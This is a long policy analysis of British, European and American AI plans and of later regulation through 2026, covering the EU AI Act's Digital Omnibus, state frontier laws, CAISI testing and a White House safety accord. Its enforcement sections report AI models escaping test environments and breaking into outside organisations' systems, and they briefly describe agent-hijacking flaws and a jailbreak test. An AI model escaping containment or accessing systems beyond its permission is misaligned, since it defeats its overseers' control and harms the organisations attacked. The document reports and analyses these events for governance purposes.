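Critics can fairly say that Clifford's plan for Britain spends more words on getting round cautious regulators than on how to regulate frontier companies. His defenders can answer that the government had asked him about opportunities and was preparing frontier legislation separately. Hogan Lovells expected a narrow bill on frontier risks, designed to avoid making British regulation look like a barrier to investment. The defence was good in January 2025, but it depended on ministers keeping their promise to legislate.

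### America: more research and testing, fewer rules

The White House admits in its plan that experts understand the inner workings of frontier models poorly and often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends a research programme on three problems:

- interpretability, or working out how a model produces its answers
- control, or keeping an AI system within set limits
- robustness, or making a system hard to trick or break

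DARPA would lead the programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Several agencies would also run a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for weaknesses.

Under the plan, CAISI would work with frontier developers to test whether their models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, nuclear or other weapons. It would also examine foreign models for backdoors. The White House reasons that because American models are the most advanced, their dangers show what rivals' models will soon be able to do. Officials would write guidelines to help agencies evaluate the AI systems they use, and regulators would eventually explore using evaluations when applying existing law.

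Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, reports that the safety community generally applauded the US plan, after an executive order and a speech by Vice President JD Vance had led them to expect much less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* praises the research and testing, and compares the proposed system of evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals. The comparison is too generous, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, while nothing in the plan would let CAISI delay a model. Developers would take part voluntarily, whereas Biden's revoked order had required them to report their test results.

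The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about advanced AI, also liked most of the proposals. His main objection in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* is that many of them are too weak to achieve their goals. He also doubts the plan's aim of open models founded on American values, because anyone who downloads a model can change how it behaves.

#### The one safety rule with enforcement

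The plan's strongest safety measure concerns biology. Scientists can order custom-made DNA from companies, and someone could use that DNA to build a dangerous virus. The White House wants every institution that receives federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that check both the requested sequence and the customer. It wants a way to enforce this rule instead of relying on institutions to report that they comply. It also wants suppliers to share data, which could help them spot a malicious customer who tries several companies.

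The requirement would apply to institutions that take federal money. A private buyer could still use a supplier that did no screening, so the requirement would protect people fully only if nearly all suppliers adopted screening. The requirement would put no duty on AI developers.

#### What the plan would remove

The US plan also makes five recommendations for reducing regulation, two of which concern federal rules in general. The White House would ask businesses and the public which regulations hinder AI, and would have agencies revise or repeal any rules, guidance or agreements that do so "unnecessarily".

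A third concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. Officials would review all FTC investigations begun under Biden to ensure that their legal theories do not "unduly burden AI innovation". They would also review final orders and consent decrees, which are settlements that bind a company, and try to change or cancel any that impose such a burden. This is the closest the plan comes to a direct retreat from regulation, because it could end duties that particular companies already had. The White House names no cases, and the effect would depend on which ones officials chose.

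Two of the US plan's measures concern state AI laws. Federal agencies that fund AI would consider a state's AI laws and limit its funding if those laws might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would examine whether state AI laws interfere with its work. A few weeks before the plan was published, the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. Threatening a state's funding is weaker than a moratorium because the state can keep its law and lose the money.

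The White House also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that are not too restrictive, but it defines neither term. Zvi would welcome pressure on states over algorithmic discrimination laws, but worries that officials might also apply it to frontier safety bills such as New York's RAISE Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that the policy could punish states for stronger transparency, safety or civil rights protections. Congress had passed no law on frontier safety, so pressure on the states could block the most likely source of binding rules.

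The US plan's cuts to NIST's guide to managing AI risk would not end any company's legal duties, because the guide is voluntary. But companies that follow it would get less advice on bias and misinformation, two of the more common complaints about AI.

#### The wider case against the plan

*What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, collects scholars' comments on the US plan. Landry Signé writes that the plan pays too little attention to accountability, ethics and transparency. Ivan Lopez objects to a "try-first" culture in healthcare, citing a review in which only 5% of studies of language models used data from real patient care. But he supports the plan's investment in evaluations, provided that hospitals act on the results.

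Nicol Turner Lee argues that NIST's work on reducing bias will end and that the FTC will have less power to hold companies liable. She is right that the plan moves in this direction, but it cannot change the FTC's legal powers, which come from Congress.

Several commentators also doubt that agencies have the staff for the safety work. Stephanie Pell, also writing for Brookings, points to the administration's mass dismissals of federal workers. Raj Korpan notes that the National Science Foundation, which the plan relies on for much of its research, had cancelled more than 1,600 grants. Frazier thinks NIST's list of tasks would stretch even a fully staffed agency. Such shortages would seriously weaken the case for the plan, because research and testing make up nearly all of its safety measures.

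The US plan also never mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*, from the conservative think tank AEI, supports the focus on competitiveness but expresses concern that the country will be unprepared for machines that can outthink their makers. Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) describes the plan's interpretability research as commendable but far from enough, and calls for the government to fund work on systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Research on control could help with that problem regardless of the terms the White House uses. The omission matters more for planning, because the White House does not say what it would do if the research failed while models kept improving.

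### Europe: making an existing law easier to follow

The European Commission's section on regulation is almost entirely about the AI Act. Its two key actions were to open an AI Act Service Desk in July 2025 and to begin asking companies about their difficulties with the law. The Service Desk would answer questions free of charge and offer tools such as decision trees, mainly for smaller companies. The consultation would help the Commission decide how to make compliance easier and whether to simplify the Act.

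The Commission also promised guidelines and faster work on technical standards, and expected member states to have regulatory sandboxes running by August 2026. It wrote that it should "in principle" gain experience with the AI Act and evaluate its effects before considering new AI legislation.

The Commission makes two slips in describing its own law. A footnote gives 2 February 2026 as the day the first prohibitions "started to apply", almost ten months after the plan came out. The correct date is 2 February 2025. More importantly, the Commission writes that the Act imposes requirements "only on high-risk AI applications". This leaves out the bans, the rules for chatbots and the part of the Act that covers frontier AI, the duties for general-purpose models.

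The Commission mentions artificial general intelligence twice in its plan, both times as a goal for Europe. It uses that goal to justify gigafactories and more investment in AI companies, but never discusses what could go wrong if Europe achieves it. The AI Act does require developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models. But the Commission proposed public support for building much more powerful systems without considering whether those requirements would be sufficient.

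#### Simplification or deregulation

Supporters of the plan can argue that the EU had just passed the most demanding AI law of the three and now needed to make it work. A small company that cannot understand its duties will probably either break them or give up on its product, and neither makes anyone safer. *EU AI Continent Plan*, an academic analysis, says the Act is so complex that national authorities could interpret it differently. It supports removing needless complexity, but warns that careless changes could weaken safeguards and make the law harder to follow. DigitalEurope, a technology lobby group, called it "encouraging" that simplification was taking priority, according to Agence Europe's *European artificial intelligence sector take wait-and-see approach to Commission's 'AI Plan'*.

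Lazaro Cabrera (2025), in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, gives the best case against it. She accepts that the plan said nothing about reopening the Act's text, which somewhat reassured people who had feared this. But she thinks the consultation prepared the way for deregulation. In February 2025 the Commission had already dropped a proposed directive on liability for damage caused by AI. She also points to an earlier package of amendments to EU sustainability laws, which officials presented as simplification but which, in her view, removed the laws' core purpose. Even cutting paperwork could do harm, she argues, because reports of serious incidents may reveal dangers that developers missed.

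The Commission's reasoning supports her concern. It wanted experience with the Act before adding new rules, but it began looking for rules to simplify when only the first provisions applied. It also asked where regulatory uncertainty was holding back AI, but the plan mentions no question about whether the Act protects people well enough. Such a consultation will probably collect more evidence for loosening the law than for tightening it. In July 2025, 52 organisations, experts and academics urged the Commission in EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025) to enforce the Act fully and not delay or reopen it. The Commission proposed amending the Act that November.

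### Why the rankings differ

The American plan devotes the largest share of its text to safety, followed by the British plan and then the European. The order is reversed for binding duties on AI developers. The EU already had a law with duties for developers of the most capable models, although these would not begin until August 2025. Britain had promised to consult on such a law. The US had cancelled its reporting duty and proposed no replacement.

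The two rankings differ mainly because plans cover what is still to be done. The Commission had already put its frontier rules into the AI Act and had little reason to propose them again. The White House opposed new rules for developers, so its plan offered mostly research and testing. If only new proposals count, the European plan comes last on this measure too. The American rule on DNA suppliers is the only new binding safety duty in any of the three plans, since Britain's promise of legislation came from ministers, not from Clifford's plan.

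The American plan includes safety proposals, but none of them would require a frontier developer to do anything.

The kind of harm matters as well:

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Tests by the AI Safety Institute, and a promised law on "critical risks" | The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks, checks on foreign models, DNA screening |
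| Loss of control | Tests by the AI Safety Institute | The same AI Act duties | Research on interpretability and control |
| Rights | Attention to marginalised groups, and privacy checks on public data | The AI Act's bans and high-risk rules | Help for courts with deepfakes, but less official guidance on bias |

The American plan is the most detailed of the three on security, and someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic could reasonably prefer it. The White House mostly treats AI risk as something that an enemy, a criminal or a foreign supplier might cause. Its plan is the weakest on rights. The EU is clearly the strongest on rights because of the AI Act, and European law does more to protect job applicants whom a recruitment system might reject unfairly.

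The three plans are harder to rank on loss of control. Only the White House proposed a new research programme on control, but it gave the programme no budget. Britain already had an institute whose staff tested whether models could escape human control, and Clifford wanted it to grow. The EU had legal duties, but its plan included no new research on the problem.

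## The EU AI Act after the plan

Between April 2025 and December 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and weakened a few other duties. The postponed rules protect people from faulty or biased systems in areas such as recruitment. The EU left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which cover frontier models, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on the date lawmakers had set in 2024.

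### The liability proposal

A person who sues over harm usually has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Both are hard to prove when nobody can explain how an AI system reached its decision. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the company behind a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume that it was at fault if it refused. If a company's fault had probably influenced a harmful output, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the output, unless the company proved otherwise.

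The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme, two months before the AI Continent Action Plan, because it did not expect agreement on it. It formally withdrew the proposal later that year.

Claimants can still use the EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive therefore matters most to people whom a biased system turns down, such as applicants for jobs or loans. It is a modest retreat from a promise, because the Parliament and the member states might never have passed that directive.

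### The Digital Omnibus from proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, so lawmakers had less than nine months to change them. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. An article on the legal site Mondaq reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but still disagreed about AI in products already covered by EU safety law. They reached a deal by mid-May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start.

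The final law differs from the Commission's proposal in several ways:

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | Once standards and guidance were ready, or by fixed latest dates | On those latest dates |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it, and companies have no duty | Companies must support it, but need not reach a set level |
| Registering systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | No longer required | Still required, with less information |
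| Marking AI-generated content from existing systems | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
| Sexual images made without consent | No new rule | Banned |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Moves to the EU's machinery law |

Parliament and the Council mostly made the text more protective, except mainly on machinery. The EU's data protection authorities had objected in January 2026 to ending the registration and staff-training duties, and lawmakers kept both in a weaker form. Lawmakers also gave companies certainty about when the rules would start, but this ruled out an earlier start.

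### What the EU postponed

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| In listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| In products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | None |

The delay applies to the main requirements for developers and to the duties of organisations that use these systems, such as telling people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

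Some of the effect could be permanent. The Act exempts a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Under the European Parliament and Council's regulation, selling one unit in time exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment system in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old calendar, the system would have had to comply from launch. Developers update software often, so many exemptions may be short, but that depends on which updates regulators treat as significant.

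Lawmakers also gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to open the regulatory sandboxes that the Commission had expected by August 2026 when it wrote its plan.

### What the EU simplified

Other changes keep a requirement but make it easier to meet. Small and medium-sized firms, and "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 staff, can document a high-risk system on a simplified form. The bodies that certify products must accept this form. All small and medium-sized firms can now run a simpler quality management system, an option the original Act gave only to the smallest firms. An organisation that has assessed a system's effects on privacy can reuse that work when it assesses the effects on fundamental rights. Bodies that want to certify AI products can submit one application instead of two.

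These changes should do little harm as long as the shorter documents still let an inspector recognise a dangerous system.

By August 2027 the Commission must also identify where product-safety laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the overlapping AI Act duties. The effect of this change is harder to predict because the Commission will judge whether two sets of rules are equivalent. The regulation forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, and Parliament and the Council can block the Commission's decisions.

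### What the EU weakened or removed

The Digital Omnibus rolled back almost nothing already in force in the EU AI Act, but it did weaken the duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, an independent online guide, concludes that nothing in force was rolled back, which overlooks this exception. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now have to take measures that "support the development" of this knowledge, and need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. A company could probably meet the new duty by offering a course, even if few of its staff learned much.

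The other reductions affect duties that had not yet started:

- **Fewer products count as high-risk.** An AI component that only assists users, improves performance or checks quality for reasons unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component. It still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- **The public register contains less.** A company can decide that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk and so avoids the high-risk rules. It must still register the system, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. National authorities can ask for its full assessment.
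- **Machinery leaves the main rules.** The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028. If it does so on time, the same protections will continue under another law. If it is late, there will be a gap.

The register is the clearest loss for people outside government. Journalists and campaigners could have used the reasons published there to find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

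### What the EU added

The Omnibus also created two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Zoe Lofgren had raised this kind of abuse at the January congressional hearing on the American plan.

The bans cover general-purpose image generators as well as "nudification" apps. A developer breaks the law if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make the banned images. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. The duty to build safeguards adds a significant obligation to a law that lawmakers were supposed to be simplifying.

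The Omnibus left the Act's original bans in force, and the transparency rules for chatbots took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

### The case for the Omnibus

The technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into steps an engineer can follow were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to have the standards ready first. The European Parliament and Council's regulation says that national authorities and the system for certifying products were also late.

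The lack of certifiers is the best reason for delaying the product rules. Some products need approval from an outside body before sale, and a manufacturer can't get it if no suitable body exists. The lack of standards is a slightly weaker reason, because a company can comply with the Act without them. But it would have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant, and regulators in different countries might disagree with its answer.

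Supporters also cite costs. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* reports that Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, presented simplification as a way to keep technology companies in Europe. The regulation's preamble describes the old staff-training duty as a particular burden on smaller firms but doesn't estimate the cost. The delay applies to companies of every size, so concern for small firms justifies the simpler forms better than it justifies giving the largest developers 16 more months.

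### The case against it

Critics object that the EU postponed people's rights because companies asked it to. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause in the Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, and 52 organisations, experts and academics urged the Commission that month not to delay or reopen the Act. The Commission nevertheless proposed a delay four months later.

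This sequence fits the claim of industry pressure but doesn't prove it. The standards were late, and the Commission might have proposed a delay without the letter. The companies also wanted to pause the duties for general-purpose models, but they didn't get that pause.

A better objection is that the EU delayed more than it needed to. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to assess them. Lawmakers could have let that duty start on time and postponed only the requirements that depended on standards or certifiers. They postponed both, so for another 16 months many people will have no right under the Act to know that such a system helped to reject them. The regulation's promise not to reduce the level of protection therefore holds, at most, for the rules as they will stand in 2028.

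### The duties and code for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models started on 2 August 2025, as the Act required. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published the Code of Practice, which developers can use to show compliance. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

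A company that follows the safety chapter writes a framework for managing risk. For each model, it then:

1. identifies the systemic risks, which must include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control
2. tests the model and estimates how serious each risk is
3. compares the results with limits it set in advance, and adds safeguards if the risk is too high
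4. sends the AI Office a report that explains why releasing the model is acceptable

Companies also agree to use independent evaluators in many cases and to report serious incidents. The chapter resembles the voluntary promises developers made in Seoul in 2024, but taking these steps now helps companies show that they comply with a law.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the law and show in another way that it does. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, codes of practice don't create a presumption that a company complies, so signing isn't a complete defence.

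For the first year the Commission had little power to check any of this. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on "qualified alerts" from a panel of independent scientists until its full powers began. Lawmakers had built this gap into the original Act, so it isn't evidence of a later retreat.

### Powers since August 2026

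On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. It can now:

1. require a developer to hand over documents and information
2. evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, if the documents are not enough or it suspects a systemic risk
3. tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
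4. fine a developer that breaks the rules or refuses to cooperate

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, set out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints outside experts.

The Omnibus strengthened the Act in one respect by expanding the AI Office's role. The Office is now the only supervisor for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter business premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. A large developer now deals with one supervisor that can examine both its model and its product, instead of up to 27 national ones.

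The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety before the new powers began. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources, subject to the normal budget process, so it guarantees no money. The office can also call on the scientific panel, which has 60 members according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

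### The first enforcement cases

The office soon had incidents to examine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

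OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the first requests went to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

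On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had taken the first enforcement step within about ten weeks of gaining its powers, but had not announced a formal investigation, restricted a model or fined anyone.

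### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Act does not apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents, because they happened during testing. Lawmakers sensibly included the exemption so that a university or start-up would not face the full law every time it tried out an idea.

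The Commission has several possible answers. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a model was already on sale when it was tested, the exemption may not apply. The Act also requires developers to test models with systemic risk adversarially, and it would be odd to require dangerous tests without regulating whether developers run them safely. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a code that covers loss of control and under which they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development.

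The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception does not seem to cover a model that escapes and attacks real companies. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither planned nor part of that purpose. The Commission probably has a stronger case if it concentrates on whether the companies properly assessed the risks of their released models and on what they did after the escapes.

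Timing could cause another problem for the case against OpenAI. The company disclosed the Hugging Face attack before 2 August, the start date for the Commission's power to issue fines. OpenAI's duties already applied, but the Commission could more easily punish a failure that continued after that date than the attack itself.

The outcome matters because a model can do serious harm before its developer sells it. In Soares's article, Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, describes current safeguards against AI threats as "entirely inadequate". The Omnibus left the research exemption unchanged, so if a court finds that the exemption covers escapes like these, the EU will have to amend the Act again to regulate them.

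## Frontier AI rules and safety institutes in the US and UK after the plans

The European Commission can now demand documents from a frontier AI developer and fine it for breaking the AI Act. Neither the US, at the federal level, nor the UK has an equivalent law. Trump cancelled the only federal reporting duty in January 2025, and California and New York have since passed laws that replace part of it. British ministers promised a frontier AI law in 2024, but the business secretary rejected one in December 2026. The government has, however, given its testing institute more money.

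### What lapsed with Biden's order

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, its binding reporting duty for frontier developers and the owners of very large computing clusters lapsed. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which is still law, so another president could restore it with a new order.

The practical loss was smaller, because the Commerce Department had collected only some reports under the order and had not finished a permanent rule when Trump took office. The rule, proposed in September 2024, would have required reports every quarter. The government mainly lost early warning, since companies had to disclose training they were still planning, while testers usually see a model only after its developer has trained it.

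Other parts of the Biden system survived. The Commerce Department kept its safety institute. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI, but agencies must still test "high-impact" systems, assess their effects and provide human oversight. These requirements protect people from faulty government systems but do not bind private developers.

### Washington's attempts to block state laws

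Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving some federal money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

Opposition to pre-emption was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, collapsed. Republican leaders tried again that autumn but failed to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill.

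Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told federal officials to:

- set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court
- list the state laws that the administration considers too burdensome
- withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws
- consider a federal reporting standard that would displace state ones
- draft a pre-emption bill for Congress, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety

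An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies' duties under state law did not change that day. But a state may hesitate to pass or enforce a law if it expects a lawsuit and a cut in funding. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations, again asking for national rules to displace burdensome state ones.

The first important court case was over a Colorado law that required companies to take reasonable care that high-risk AI systems did not discriminate, for instance in hiring or lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one that relies more on telling people about automated decisions. The lawsuit can't be the only reason, because Colorado's governor and many local companies had wanted changes since 2024. But people in Colorado lost a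 protection the state had promised them, and the EU similarly delayed protections for Europeans when it postponed its high-risk rules.

None of these steps cancelled the frontier laws in California or New York. Some developers would accept national rules in their place. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and safety conditions for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these duties have to be built in sequence, and that the most important ones depend on steps that OpenAI does not spell out. An auditor, for instance, can do little without a standard to check a company against. If Congress displaced state laws before those steps were complete, working state duties could end years before the federal ones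 had any effect.

### California and New York

In September 2025, two months after the American plan came out, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). He had vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill in 2024. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order against state AI laws. New York has since amended the act to resemble California's.

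| | Biden's order | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Report training, security and test results to the federal government | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
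| Serious incidents | No general duty to report | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | None set in the order | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The main duties in both states apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California also protects employees who report serious dangers.

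These laws add binding duties, and in some ways go further than Biden's order. His order gave information to officials, while California's law also gives it to the public, so outside researchers can check whether a company is following its own framework. Large developers in California must also summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. California's law can therefore cover a dangerous model before it goes on sale, at a stage where lawyers doubt that the EU's AI Act applies.

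Neither state has restored the lost federal duties to give advance notice of a planned training run or to register large computing clusters. Officials in both states must also rely heavily on what companies decide to write, because each developer chooses its own safety framework and the law mainly requires it to publish the framework, follow it and tell the truth about it. New York's original bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not.

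California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a similar attack might not count under that heading. It might still count as an incident if a model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

California's penalties are small for the companies concerned. A developer with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Bad publicity would probably worry it more than the California fine.

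### The American institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The institute's testing is better evidence of whether the US lost capacity than its change of name is.

The testing continued, and in September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Combined with an attack on the underlying model, the flaws could have let someone take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing works well for flaws like these because the company itself wants a secure product.

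CAISI also tests rivals' models, as the American plan recommended. That same month it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Buyers can use that information, but the American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad. CAISI also published its methods, which makes the results easier for others to check.

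CAISI already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has therefore kept its capacity to test models, but developers can still refuse testing, and CAISI has no power to delay a model that does badly.

Other parts of the government can sometimes restrict a model, as they did in June 2026 when they limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's models. Those limits did not protect Americans from the models, and case-by-case restrictions give developers little idea of what they must do to avoid the next one.

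### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration obtained new safety promises from the largest American developers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* identifies the signed text as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which Musk's SpaceX now owns. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both sell access to frontier models.

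The accord's four commitments cover internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that they include protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, as had happened in that summer's incidents. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

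He signed an order the same day telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition, so the new term created no new duties.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the news site Semafor reported that the six companies had agreed to a set of deadlines, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the full timetable:

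| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

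The companies agreed these dates with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs.

The accord's signatories have voluntarily committed to outside audits, a strict promise that no American frontier AI law requires, but its enforcement is weak. Neither California nor New York requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. California requires large developers to say how far they used independent evaluators, but a company can answer that it used none.

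A weakness is that no one is required to penalise a company that misses a date. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business claims, so a company that falsely claimed to have held an audit might face a case, but the penalty would be for the false claim rather than the missing audit. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, and each company's standards will be internal. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company follows its own rules without showing that those rules are good enough.

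Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". This is fair about enforcement, but it understates how much the administration's position had changed. In its July 2025 plan, the administration did not ask any frontier developer to hire an auditor or put a board committee in charge of safety. By December 2026 the White House was setting dates for both. Companies will find it harder to ignore a promise when the government also buys their products and can restrict their exports.

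The US therefore has a commitment and some political pressure, but no duty under federal law. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, officials could enforce only what the text of these promises requires.

### Britain's missing frontier bill

British ministers had promised to consult on a frontier AI law by spring 2025. In June the Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had delayed the bill until the next session of Parliament so that he could prepare a broader bill. When that session began in 2026, the UK still had no frontier AI law.

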